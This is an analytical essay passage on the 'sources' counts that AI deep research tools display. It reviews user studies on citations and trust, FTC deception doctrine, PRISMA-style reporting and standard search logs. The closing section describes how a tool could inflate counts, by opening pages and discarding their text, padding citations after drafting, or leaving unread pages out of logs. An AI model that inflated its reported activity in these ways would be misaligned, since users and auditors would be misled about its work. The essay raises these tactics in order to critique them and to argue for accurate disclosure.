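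The Gemini team talked more about waiting times in its February 2025 interview with Latent Space. The transcript puts several speakers under one name, but it is clear from context that this account is the team's. They had built two versions of the tool, a "hardcore" mode that took 15 minutes and the five-minute version they released. One of them had asked the engineers for a hard stop at ten minutes, expecting users to leave after that. Faster responses had improved satisfaction and retention on earlier Google products, but the team was surprised to find that Deep Research users valued the work the tool appeared to be doing.

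The same team member first realised this when the investor Jason Calacanis asked whether the tool really produced the answer in ten seconds and then made him wait. His question could also mean that he suspected the wait was for show.

A speaker in the same passage, probably one of the hosts, said that people are impressed when a tool searches 70 websites, even if 30 are irrelevant. A speaker who is also hard to identify said that users who could set the amount of searching would always choose the maximum. In the episode notes, Latent Space describes a "honeymoon" period in which people consider more time, tool calls or search results good because quality is hard to evaluate.

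The team could observe far more users than any outside researcher could, but these are impressions, not measurements. Users also experienced the wait, the list of websites and the long report together, so they may have stayed because they liked the reports, regardless of the number on the screen.

### Complaints about unused sources

Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2024), in *Search Engines in an AI Era*, observed people using AI search engines and looking through the sources. The later DeepTRACE audit builds on this study. After a pilot with three people, the researchers held 90-minute video sessions with 21 participants, who all had or were pursuing a PhD. Seven used YouChat, seven Bing Copilot and seven Perplexity, and everyone also used Google Search for comparison.

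Participants first asked questions from their own field, so they could judge the answers. They then asked one-sided questions on public debates, such as "Why should zoos exist?" They said what they were thinking as they read, and the researchers sorted the comments into themes.

Thirteen of the 21 participants complained that the search engine listed more sources than it used. The researchers call this "buffing", meaning that the list gives a false impression of thoroughness. YouChat cited every source it listed, and the paper attributes the complaint to users of the other two products. If so, 13 of the 14 people who could have seen the problem mentioned it.

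One participant said the answer gave "the impression of multiple sources" but came from only one. The longer list made the answer look worse to another participant, who asked why the search engine hadn't used a listed article that looked more reliable than those it cited.

Nineteen participants complained that the answers relied on too few sources, about three on average. Twelve noticed that sources listed under different numbers had the same content. In one case, Perplexity listed eight sources, many of them duplicates.

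Participants' comments also show why a long list can impress people who don't check it. One admitted to seeing a citation and assuming it was valid without verifying it. Another said even 300 sources wouldn't help, because checking each one would be extra work.

These participants probably noticed more than ordinary users would, because they were experts asked to comment aloud on answers in their own field. They also saw short lists they could check in a few minutes, whereas the average YouChat deep research report in 2025 had 57 sources. The study is good evidence that people dislike padding when they discover it, but it can't show how often they do, or how they interpret a number such as "85 sources" when they never open the list.

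### Votes for answers with more citations

Larger studies have compared the citations in an answer with how people vote. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a website where two anonymous models with web search answered the same question and the user could vote for the better answer. They collected 12,652 votes between March and May 2025.

The researchers used a Bradley-Terry model, which estimates the strength of each AI model from its wins and losses. They added a term for the difference in the number of citations:

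log-odds that answer A wins = strength of A − strength of B + β × (A's citations − B's citations, normalised)

The coefficient for citation count was 0.209. If one unit of the normalised difference is a standard deviation, as is usual in this kind of analysis, an answer with one standard deviation more citations would win about 55% of votes against an answer from an equally strong model. The same calculation for answer length (β = 0.334) gives about 58%. The link with citations was strongest for questions that asked for analysis, which are probably the closest to deep research, and was not significant for requests for practical guidance.

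For about 800 conversations, the researchers also had a language model check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Supporting citations were associated with more votes (β = 0.29), but so were irrelevant ones (β = 0.27). The researchers concluded that the mere presence of citations may influence users.

This is plausible, but the votes don't prove it. Answers with many irrelevant citations also tend to make many claims, and users may have voted for the detail or the length. The paper appears to estimate the effects of length and citations separately, so part of the 0.209 could be due to length. Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as purely correlational. Their users also weren't indifferent to the sources, since citing Wikipedia was associated with fewer votes and citing technical sites such as Stack Overflow with more.

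Experts seem less impressed by high citation counts. *SciArena* (2025) describes a site similar to Search Arena where researchers vote on answers to questions about the scientific literature. The number of citations mattered less there than in Search Arena, while supporting citations were associated with more votes (0.155) and irrelevant ones with fewer.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of SciArena's comparisons. They controlled for the length of the answers and how much of their content was unique, and they separated the number of citations from their diversity. They measured diversity as

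−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. An answer that cites one source 12 times has a diversity of 0, and one that cites 12 sources once each has a diversity of about 3.6, although both have 12 citations.

An increase of one standard deviation in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points. This need not contradict Search Arena, because once diversity is held constant, extra citations are largely repeat citations to the same sources, which can clutter the text. A source count ignores repeats, so it is closer to diversity than to the number of citations. The experts therefore slightly preferred answers with a wider range of sources and probably disliked the repetition.

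Hou and colleagues found the same two tendencies in a second set of 169 comparisons, judged by 31 annotators with PhD-level expertise. In this set, the judges were also less likely to choose answers whose reference list didn't match the citations in the text. The measure of mismatch combines listed sources that the text never cites, which annoyed the participants in the usability study, and citations with no entry in the list.

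### A trial with random citations

Only an experiment that changes the citations but not the answer can show that the citations themselves affect trust. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) ran one with 303 people in March 2024, described in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. Each participant asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers, and the researchers cut them to at most three sentences.

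The researchers randomly assigned participants to see zero, one or five citations with every answer. Of those who saw citations, some got pages that a Google search had found for the answer, and others got pages that belonged to earlier participants' questions.

| Citations per answer | Average trust (out of 10) | Participants who checked at least one citation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.73 | |
| 1 | 8.10 | 24 of 96 |
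| 5 | 8.17 | 59 of 101 |

Adding one citation raised trust by 0.37 points, or about 0.16 standard deviations. Going from one to five added only another 0.07 points, which was not significant. If source counts worked the same way, users would care whether a report had any sources but not whether it had 12 or 85. But five citations are already plenty for a three-sentence answer, so people may judge a long report differently.

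Ding and colleagues also report that citations raised trust even when they were random, but their figures support this only weakly. In their regression, citations raised trust by 0.39 points and making them random lowered it by 0.27, so answers with random citations scored about 0.13 points higher than answers with none. Both estimates have standard errors of about 0.09, so the true difference could easily be zero. The analysis also seems to treat the 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten, which makes all the results look more precise than they are.

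Participants checked citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, and "checking" meant moving the mouse over a citation number to see the address. They gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. People may check when they already have doubts, or they may lose trust because of what they find. Participants shown five citations were more than twice as likely to check at least one, but with five numbers on the screen, they were also more likely to move the mouse over one by accident.

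### Watching a program work

A source count that climbs during a run also gives users a sense of effort. *The Labor Illusion* (Buell and Norton, 2011) studied this sense of effort using an imitation travel website that searched for flights. All participants got the same flights, but some watched a changing list of the sites being searched and the fares found so far, while others saw only a progress bar.

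In an experiment with 266 people, those who watched the search rated the service's value at 5.36 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.96 for those who saw only a progress bar. The difference is a little under half a standard deviation, much larger than the effect of citations in the trial by Ding and colleagues. In another experiment, 118 people tried two travel sites, one of which gave its results instantly. When the other site showed its work, more than 60% preferred it, even when it took a minute. When it showed only a progress bar for a minute, 23% preferred it.

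Two further experiments come closer to testing a source count. In one, with 143 people, some participants saw the message "We are preparing to search 100 sites" and a list of the sites, then waited 30 seconds with only a progress bar. Afterwards they guessed, on average, that the service had searched 53 sites. People who had watched the search guessed 28, and people who had seen only the bar guessed 21.

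How much people valued the service didn't depend only on how many sites they believed it had searched. The group that saw the message believed the number was highest, but rated the service 4.49, above the 3.82 from people who saw only the bar and below the 5.13 from those who watched the search. When results came instantly, the message made no significant difference to ratings or guesses. A large number may therefore help a little when a wait makes it believable, but watching the work had a bigger effect.

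In the other experiment, the service searched either three or 36 sites, and 116 people rated it after a 30-second wait. The results page showed everyone the number of sites, including those who had seen only a progress bar.

| Sites searched | Value, progress bar only | Value, watched the search | Average guess at the number of sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.44 | 4.65 | 7 |
| 36 | 4.47 | 5.16 | 13 |

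People who saw only the bar valued 36 sites almost exactly as much as three. One reason may be that many participants didn't take in the number. Those with 36 sites guessed on average that there were 13, and those with three guessed seven.

Buell and Norton found no significant effect of the number of sites. But among people who watched the search, 36 sites scored half a point higher than three, or about half a standard deviation. With an average of 29 people per group, the experiment had only about an even chance of detecting a difference of that size between two groups. The 36-site search also differed in other ways, with a faster-moving list and a results page that offered 433 flights instead of 15. The result is therefore weak evidence that people ignore a number they watch going up, and somewhat better evidence that they ignore one they see only at the end.

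Visible effort can also lower people's opinion of a service when the result is poor. In a final experiment, 280 people used an imitation dating site that showed a counter running through 127 possible matches. People shown an unattractive match valued the site less if they had watched it search for 15 seconds than if they had got the same match instantly (2.47 compared with 3.24). Users of a deep research tool may still give it credit for its effort when the result is poor, because an unsupported statement in a report is less obvious than an unattractive photo.

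### Waiting and watching in chatbots

Two experiments from 2026 suggest that how a chatbot delivers an answer affects how people judge its content. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people writing or advice tasks and made a chatbot pause for two, nine or 20 seconds before each answer. People in the two-second group rated the answers as less thoughtful and less useful. Many participants took a longer pause to mean that the AI was deliberating, although some who waited a long time became frustrated or doubted its reliability.

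*Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) used data from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors vote between two anonymous models. When a visitor entered a prompt that a model had already answered, the site randomly either generated a new answer, which appeared word by word, or displayed the stored one all at once. Many of the stored texts had appeared in both ways, so the researchers could compare votes for identical wording. Across 265 texts, the same answer won 57% of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once. Voters also called it less complete, and more often called it superficial or incorrect, when it appeared at once.

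Among answers that appeared gradually, slower ones didn't win more votes. The estimates rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points per doubling of the wait. This agrees with Buell and Norton's finding that watching the work matters more than the time it takes. It fits less well with Tan and colleagues' results, though they varied only the pause before the first word. Chen and colleagues point out that gradual text may be easier to read, so their result doesn't prove that people were rewarding effort.

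If people can judge the same words to be less complete because of how they appeared, a source count could plausibly change how complete a report seems, though neither experiment included a list of websites or a wait of several minutes.

More information about sources can also reduce trust. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that answers questions about research papers and shows the evidence for each claim in an answer. Each of the 26 participants used both this interface and a simpler one. They reported less trust in the language model with the detailed interface (a difference of 0.44 standard deviations), but the change in how much they relied on its answers was not significant. The paper suggests that learning the interface may have left them little time for editing. People may also say they trust a tool less and still use its answers in the same way.

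### How to test the number itself

None of these experiments varied only the displayed number of consulted sources. Ding and colleagues varied citations, which readers can see in the text and check. Buell and Norton came closer, but the speed of their display and the number of flights changed along with the number of sites.

A better test could use the invented report on electric buses. Every participant would read the same text with the same 12 citations, but some would see no number above it, and the others would see "12 sources", "25 sources" or "85 sources". The researchers would have to hide the source panel, since a list of 85 addresses would give participants more information than the number alone.

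After reading, participants would estimate how many pages the tool had read in full and rate how thorough and trustworthy the report was. The estimate would show what they took the number to mean, and the ratings would show whether it mattered to them. Because people's stated trust in a report can differ from how much they rely on it, the report should also contain a statement that its cited source doesn't support. The researchers could then record who opens that citation and who repeats the statement when asked to advise the town.

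A study could let half of the participants watch the source count rise during a wait and show the other half only the final number. This would separate the effect of the number from the effect of visible effort. People may also not know whether 85 sources is a lot, so a second part should ask them to choose between two equally good reports with randomly assigned source counts.

The test would need about 400 people for each version of the line, or 1,600 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which is about the size of the effect in Ding and colleagues' trial. Most of these studies had far fewer people.

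## Whether the counts mislead and how to report them accurately

A source count can mislead people without being false. A count is false if it doesn't match its label. In the invented run about electric buses, "Read 85 sources" would be false because text from only 25 pages reached the model. "85 sources" would be ambiguous because the label fits more than one stage of the run. "Found 85 pages" would be accurate, but if no other number appeared above the report, some users would probably assume that the report drew on all 85.

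Outsiders can seldom prove that a displayed count is false, since companies rarely define it precisely enough to check. The case against a bare line such as "85 sources" therefore rests on how people understand it. It has four premises:

1. People take "N sources" to mean that the tool read N sources and based the report on them.
2. The tool often read far fewer.
3. People judge the depth of the research partly by the number.
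4. The provider has the data to label the number better.

People who overestimate how much the tool read have a false belief, even if it doesn't change what they do. The belief matters if it affects how much they trust the report, and the provider is responsible for it if a better label would have prevented it.

### Objections to the argument

Reading a snippet is a fair equivalent of consulting a page if the snippet contains the needed fact, as a dictionary entry does for someone who looks up a word. If the snippet leads the model to skip the page, the model has done something closer to seeing the dictionary's spine on a shelf. A provider could still defend counting all 85 pages by defining a "source" as anything the model consulted, in OpenAI's loose sense of the word, since the model looked at a snippet of each page, but that definition covers the skipped pages too.

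People would be wrong even if they assumed only that the model received the main text of half of the 85 pages, so the argument doesn't depend on them thinking it read every page in full.

A more serious problem is that no experiment has measured what people take "85 sources" to mean. They may already discount such numbers, as Buell and Norton's participants did when they guessed 53 after seeing a message about 100 sites. The same discount would turn 85 sources into about 45, still nearly twice the 25 pages that reached the model. This loose comparison suggests that people may not discount the number enough.

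How people understand a source count also depends on what else the company has told them. People don't assume that a search engine has read every result it lists, but Perplexity says in its help article that its Research mode "reads hundreds of sources". Someone who has seen that claim has good reason to think any total on the screen is the number of pages read.

Another reply is that screening many pages is real work. The Gemini team told Latent Space that their tool usually explores all the topics in its plan before narrowing to particular sources. They also said extra computing time lets the model either explore more or verify information it probably already has. Pages the tool looks at and rejects can improve the report, so a count that left them out would understate the research.

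This is a good reason to display the number of results screened, but not to describe them as read. A recruiter who screens 85 applications and interviews 12 people has done some work on all 85, but she would mislead her employer if she reported 85 interviews.

The claim that tools read far fewer pages than they count has to be assessed separately for each product. It is well supported for some research agents, such as Kimi K2.6, which found about 60 documents per question and opened one. It is harder to establish for the counts that commercial products display, because companies rarely explain which stage of the research they are counting. It may be false for some products. In the DeepTRACE audit, GPT-5 deep research appeared to cite all of the roughly 18 sources it listed, so a count based on that list would not be inflated.

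Users may also ignore the number, as some of Buell and Norton's participants seemed to do. But some Gemini users tried to push it as high as they could, and companies advertise such numbers, presumably because they expect customers to care. The advertising is weaker evidence about a counter that runs during the research, which may be there mainly to reassure users that the tool hasn't frozen. If users do ignore the number, a provider loses nothing by labelling it more accurately.

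Providers can observe most of what they would need for a better label. OpenAI already logs searches and page openings separately. It also requires developers who show its web results to users to include prominent, clickable citations in the text, and it could add a similar rule for source counts.

Some providers could object that they already disclose the difference. Gemini was designed to list sources read and sources used separately, and xAI gives developers separate lists of sources encountered and cited. The objection succeeds if a product shows two clearly labelled lists next to each other. It is less convincing if people first see one large total and have to open a panel and count the entries to find the smaller number. Participants in Ding and colleagues' trial checked citations for only about a tenth of the answers that had them.

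Finally, a company that wanted to avoid criticism could hide the sources it didn't cite. Publishers could then no longer see that a tool had used their pages without credit. Audits would also be harder, as they were with GPT-4o's apparently trimmed logs. The argument is a reason to label the longer list better, but not to remove it.

The argument remains strong against a single unlabelled total of surfaced results, but the objections defeat it where a product labels each list clearly. Its least certain premise is what people take "sources" to mean, which a fairly inexpensive survey could test.

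### The US test for deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces the law against deceptive advertising, has a general test that could apply to source counts. In its *Policy Statement on Deception*, the FTC (1983) gives three elements:

- A statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers. The FTC does not have to show that it actually deceived anyone.
- The consumers are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
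- The matter is "material", meaning that it is likely to affect people's choice of a product or their conduct regarding it.

The test covers both express and implied claims. In an FTC guide for businesses, a mouthwash ad that says "prevents colds" makes an express claim, while one that says "kills the germs that cause colds" implies the same thing. "Read 85 sources" would be an express claim that the tool read them, and "85 sources" could imply it. The FTC can often identify an implied claim from the wording and context, but in other cases it requires outside evidence, such as a survey, that reasonable consumers understand the wording that way.

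If reasonable consumers take a statement in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. But sellers aren't responsible for every misunderstanding. The FTC's example is that a few people may believe all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but a bakery doesn't deceive anyone by using the name. It would probably be just as unreasonable for a user to think that human researchers had read the 85 pages, but it would be reasonable to think that the model had.

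The audience also matters because the FTC judges a claim aimed at a particular group by how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. Developers reading about a "sources" field in technical documentation are more likely than consumers to know that a search can return pages the tool never opens, so the same number is more likely to mislead users of a consumer app.

An omission can also deceive. According to the FTC's guide, an advertisement for a collection of books would be deceptive if it didn't disclose that the books were abridged. A source count made up largely of snippets has a similar problem. The comparison isn't perfect, since book buyers want the books themselves, while users of a research tool mainly want the report.

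Under the FTC's approach to fine print, accurate text elsewhere may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may only glance at the headline. The FTC advises companies to put qualifying information close to the claim it qualifies. Products should therefore show the number of cited sources next to the larger total, rather than in a panel that users have to open or on a help page.

The FTC presumes that express claims are material. It quotes the Supreme Court's reasoning that a business willing to promote its products presumably believes consumers are interested in the advertising. The FTC can also presume that an implied claim is material if it concerns a central characteristic of the product, such as its performance. The number of sources a research tool reads is arguably such a characteristic. If the FTC disagreed, it could ask for a survey or other evidence that consumers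 care about the number.

The table shows how the test would apply to four lines that could appear above the invented report. The results are predictions, since the FTC does not appear to have ruled on a source count.

| Line above the report | Is it true? | Probable result under the FTC's test |
|---|---|---|
| "Read 85 sources" | No | Deceptive, as an express and false claim |
| "85 sources" | Depends on what "sources" means | Deceptive if evidence shows that reasonable users take it to mean pages read, and that this matters to them |
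| "Found 85 pages" | Yes | Deceptive only if the rest of the display or the advertising suggests that the tool read them |
| "Found 85 pages, received text from 25, cited 12" | Yes | Probably not deceptive |

Vague claims are safer for companies. The FTC generally doesn't pursue obvious exaggeration that ordinary consumers don't take seriously, and it would struggle to prove that "many sources" was false. "Hundreds of sources" is specific enough to check, and advertisers must have evidence for such claims before making them, presumably logs of typical runs in this case. The FTC looks most closely at claims that consumers would have trouble evaluating, and users have no way to see how many pages reached the model.

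These rules also apply to products that use AI. In comments to the FTC published by the think tank TechFreedom, Sayyed (2026) cites the agency's recent actions against DoNotPay, IntelliVision, Evolv Technologies and Workado over claims about the performance of AI products. None of these cases was about the number of sources a research tool had read.

In July 2026, the FTC proposed a separate statement on AI and deception. In its request for comments, the FTC (2026) said it was concerned about companies that distort their systems' outputs for undisclosed ideological ends. Source counts are a different matter, but part of the proposal suggests how the FTC might treat them. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI Laws* (2026), false outputs caused by technical limitations would not in themselves be a concern under the proposal,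 but misrepresenting how often they occur could be. By the same logic, a company may deceive users if it counts a page as read when its tool failed to open it, even though the failure itself is not deceptive.

The FTC has also become more reluctant to restrict AI companies in some respects. In *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, DiResta cites the agency's decision to set aside an order against the company Rytr. But he adds that the FTC still pursues companies over deceptive claims about what their AI products can do, and a false source count would be such a claim.

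### Why a provider might prefer the larger number

A count can mislead even if nobody intends it to. Latent Space argues that companies have perverse incentives as long as people accept more time, tool calls or search results as signs of quality. People do this partly because quality is hard to judge and nobody knows how good a report could get. One speaker in the interview said that being inefficient is good for the company because people care about quantity. These quantities are somewhat connected to quality, but Latent Space says nobody knows how strong the connection is or whether it holds in longer runs.

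The number of surfaced results is the cheapest count to increase. xAI charges developers $5 per 1,000 web searches, so the 12 searches in the invented run would cost six cents. If each search returned 20 results instead of ten, the number of surfaced results would double from 120 to 240 without raising that cost. Opening more pages costs more because the model has to process their text. A company that competes on an undefined source count therefore has a reason to count surfaced results rather than pages read.

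Competition also makes it risky for one company to report its counts more accurately on its own. Suppose two tools each find 85 pages and read 25. If one displays "85 sources" and the other "25 pages read", the second will look less thorough to anyone who doesn't know that the labels measure different things. A common definition would remove this disadvantage.

There is little evidence that companies deliberately inflate their counts. The Gemini team said they did nothing deliberate to control the number of websites, and they released the faster of the two versions they had built. They also don't seem to have regarded activity as a measure of quality. When testing new versions, they automatically tracked figures such as the number of research steps, but took a large change only as a sign that the new version behaved differently, for better or worse. They relied on human evaluators to judge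 whether reports were comprehensive and well grounded in their sources.

The argument dates from February 2025, when these products were new and Latent Space expected the "honeymoon" to be temporary. Researchers have since built many tests of report quality. But someone with a single report on electric buses still has to check the sources to judge it, while the source count takes a second to read.

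### One number for each stage

The simplest remedy is to show a separate number for each stage that the provider can observe. For the invented run, the line above the report could be:

"12 searches found 85 different pages. The tool opened 30, received text from 25 and cited 12."

This line leaves out two of the six possible counts. It omits the total of 120 surfaced results because that number includes repeats and most users don't need it. It omits the 15 used sources because a provider can't reliably identify them. It also uses "pages" instead of "sources", which makes the unit clear.

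If there is room for only one number, the 12 cited pages are the best choice, because users can check them against the report. Clicking that number could show the others. While the tool is working, it could display "61 pages found, 18 opened" instead of a single rising total.

A provider could add the number of words the model received, since 25 pages might amount to 2,000 words or 50,000. It could also name the five pages that gave no usable text. A user with a subscription to one of the two paywalled sites could then read the page and see whether it changed the conclusion.

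A longer line could confuse people. None of the trust experiments tested whether people understand the difference between a page a tool found and one it opened, so a provider should test the wording before relying on it.

### What systematic reviewers report

Researchers who write systematic reviews faced much the same problem long before deep research tools existed. A systematic review uses explicit methods to find and combine all the studies on a question, such as whether a drug works. Reviewers may start with thousands of search results and end with a handful of studies. Under the PRISMA guideline (Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic reviews and Meta-Analyses), reviewers should report the numbers from the first search to the final selection, ideally in a flow diagram.

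Page, McKenzie and colleagues (2021), in *The PRISMA 2020 statement*, use different words for what reviewers count at each stage. A "record" is the title or abstract of a document in a database, a "report" is the document itself, and a "study" is the investigation that it describes. A record is therefore similar to a surfaced result with its snippet, and a report is similar to a web page. (A "report" in this sense is one of the inputs to a review, unlike the report that a deep research tool writes.)

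The companion paper *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration* quotes a review that found 1,333 records. After removing duplicates, the reviewers screened 1,092, examined 34 documents in full and included six papers. The first number is more than 200 times the last, a much larger ratio than in the invented run. But readers are unlikely to conclude that the reviewers read 1,333 papers, because the reviewers labeled every number.

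The numbers from the invented run fit into the same structure.

| PRISMA stage | Equivalent in the invented run | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Records identified | Surfaced results | 120 |
| Duplicates removed | Repeated addresses | 35 |
| Records screened | Distinct surfaced results | 85 |
| Records excluded | Pages the tool never opened | 55 |
| Reports sought | Fetched pages | 30 |
| Reports not retrieved | Pages without usable text | 5 |
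| Reports assessed | Parsed pages | 25 |
| Reports excluded, with reasons | Off the subject or repetitive | 10 |
| Reports included | Used sources, of which 12 were cited | 15 |

Each loss has its own row, so a reader can check that the numbers add up. Under PRISMA, reviewers should also cite studies that seemed to qualify but were excluded, and explain why. A research tool could do the same for a few important pages that it rejected. For example, it might say it left out an often-quoted cost estimate because the figures were ten years old. This would be more useful than a list of 13 uncited pages with no reasons given.

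Several of PRISMA's rules address problems that also affect source counts. Rethlefsen and Page (2022), in *PRISMA 2020 and PRISMA-S*, explain that Google shows at most 1,000 results for any search, so reviewers should never report more than that. Many reviewers decide in advance how many results they will look through, and they should report that number unless the search returned fewer. A research tool that followed this rule would count only the results that reached the model, even if the search engine had found millions.

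Rethlefsen and Page have also seen diagrams that switch from counting reports to counting studies, such as one in which reviewers assessed 50 reports, excluded 40 and included eight studies. The ten remaining reports covered only eight studies because two of the studies had each appeared in two reports, but the diagram makes it seem that two reports are missing. The same confusion can arise if a research tool counts pages at one stage and websites at the next, or counts ten copies of a news agency story as ten independent sources.

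For places such as websites and reference lists, an earlier version of the diagram often led reviewers to enter only the items that met their criteria, not everything they had found. A search log that contains only cited pages has the same defect. The 2020 version therefore makes it explicit that reviewers should report the total from each source.

PRISMA's record also shows how hard it is to get people to follow a reporting standard. Almost 200 journals and organisations had endorsed the 2009 version, and observational studies linked its use with more complete reporting. Yet *PRISMA2020*, a paper on software for drawing PRISMA flow diagrams, cites an assessment in which only half of the reviews included a flow diagram, and the diagrams were generally of low quality. Journals can reject a review that omits the diagram, but nobody has comparable power over the source count in a chatbot.

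A complete PRISMA diagram doesn't mean a review was done well. Page and colleagues warn against using PRISMA to assess how well reviewers did their work, because it covers only what they should report. Reviewers can search the wrong databases, exclude the best study by mistake and still produce a diagram whose numbers add up.

The comparison also fails near the end of the process, because human reviewers explicitly decide whether to include each study and record the decision, while a language model may receive 25 pages and start writing without making any such decision. A provider could instruct the model to mark each page as included or excluded and give a reason, but the model could still take a figure from a page it had marked as excluded. The rows down to "Reports assessed" could come from the tool's logs, but the last two rows would depend on the model's account of its own work.

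### A standard search log

Better numbers on the screen would still require users to trust the provider's counting. The researchers who measured the attribution gap propose that all providers release search logs in a common format, so that outsiders can do the counting themselves. Every document that a search retrieves would carry two pieces of information, from the moment of retrieval to the final answer:

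- an identifier, which is either the page's address or a "hash" of it
- a relevance score or rank, which shows how well the search system thought the document matched the query

A hash is a short code that software calculates from an address or a file. The same input always gives the same code, but nobody can calculate the input from the code. A publisher could therefore hash its own article and look for the result in a log, while the log would not reveal any copyrighted text. Developers could record the data with existing tools such as OpenTelemetry, an open standard for tracking what software does.

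With such a log, an outsider could list the retrieved pages, check which ones the answer cited and compare the scores of the cited and uncited pages. Suppose a city's own evaluation of its electric buses ranked first in a search during the invented run, but the report didn't cite it. An auditor could read the evaluation and decide whether the report should have included it. The auditor couldn't tell which pages to check from the attribution gap of 73 pages alone.

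The researchers suggest that people could identify from the log every page the model "actually saw". For that, the log should also record which stage each page reached and how much of its text the model received, because a surfaced result has an identifier and a score whether or not the tool opens the page. Anyone could then calculate all the observable counts for the invented run.

A hash of a source's address is an imperfect identifier because it stays the same when the publisher rewrites the page, and because two addresses for one document produce different hashes. A hash of the text avoids both problems, but correcting a single comma changes it completely. A log could include both hashes.

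Relevance scores are hard to compare between companies, because one search system might score pages from 0 to 1 and another might have no upper limit. Ranks are easier to compare, but scores and ranks are both the search system's estimates from before the model has read anything, so they can't show how much a page contributed to the report.

An outsider also can't tell from a log whether it is complete. A publisher could compare the log with the visits its own server recorded, and a visit missing from the log would be suspicious. This check fails if the tool used a stored copy of the page, because the company may have downloaded that copy weeks earlier.

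The researchers expect Google to resist such a standard because it owns a major search engine and a family of language models, and because publishers could use the data to demand payment. A smaller company such as Perplexity might use openness to attract customers. The researchers therefore suggest that business customers require standard logs in their contracts and that regulators mandate them. Contracts may bring this about sooner than regulation, because legal, medical and financial firms already want to know where an answer came from and might pay more for a product that shows them.

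### Whether a page influenced the report

None of these remedies can establish whether a parsed page influenced the text. A log can show that 2,000 words of a transport study reached the model, but the model may have used nothing from them, taken one figure or based the whole argument on them. Citations can't establish this either, since a model can cite a page it didn't use.

A provider could get some evidence of which pages influenced a report by saving the text of the 25 parsed pages, removing one page and having the model write the report again. If the statement about the depot's wiring disappeared whenever the transport study was missing, the study probably influenced it. One comparison would not be enough, because a model's wording varies between attempts. Testing a single run with 20 reports based on all the pages and 20 more for each missing page would require 520 reports.

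Even this would miss sources that can replace each other. If a brochure and a news article both give the price of a bus, removing either one changes nothing, so neither would seem to matter. To catch every such case, the provider would have to test all of the more than 33 million possible combinations of the 25 pages.

The test would also miss pages that influenced the research earlier. A blog post may have led the model to search for the transport study, even if none of the post's content appears in the report. To detect this, the provider would have to repeat the whole run without the blog post, and the new searches might return different pages for unrelated reasons.

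A provider could still run such tests on a sample of reports and publish the average share of parsed pages that made a detectable difference. For an individual report, displaying "13 pages read but not cited" would be more accurate than guessing how many of the 13 were used.

### How a company could inflate a finer count

More precise counts would give companies new numbers to compete on. If users came to prefer tools that open many pages, a tool could open 100 and discard the text of 90. If the count covered only pages whose text reached the model, the tool could pass along one paragraph from each. Reporting the number of words as well would reveal this, but the tool could then load long, irrelevant documents. Processing the extra text would cost more, and it could make the report worse.

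A tool could also pad its citations by writing the report first and then searching for pages that agree with it, or by adding citations to sentences that don't need them, such as "Many towns operate buses." A log with the time of each request would show which pages the tool opened after it finished the draft. But a careful tool also checks its facts at that point, so late requests don't prove padding.

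The ratio of pages cited to pages read can mislead more than a total. The invented report cites 12 of the 25 pages that reached the model, or 48%. The tool could raise this to 100% by leaving the other 13 out of the log, or by never reading them. Not reading them could also make the report less reliable, if some of them would have confirmed a figure or revealed a mistake.

A count of pages that support the statements they are cited for would be among the hardest to inflate, because anyone can open the pages and check. Copies of the same press release could still raise it, so an auditor would also have to check whether the sources are independent.
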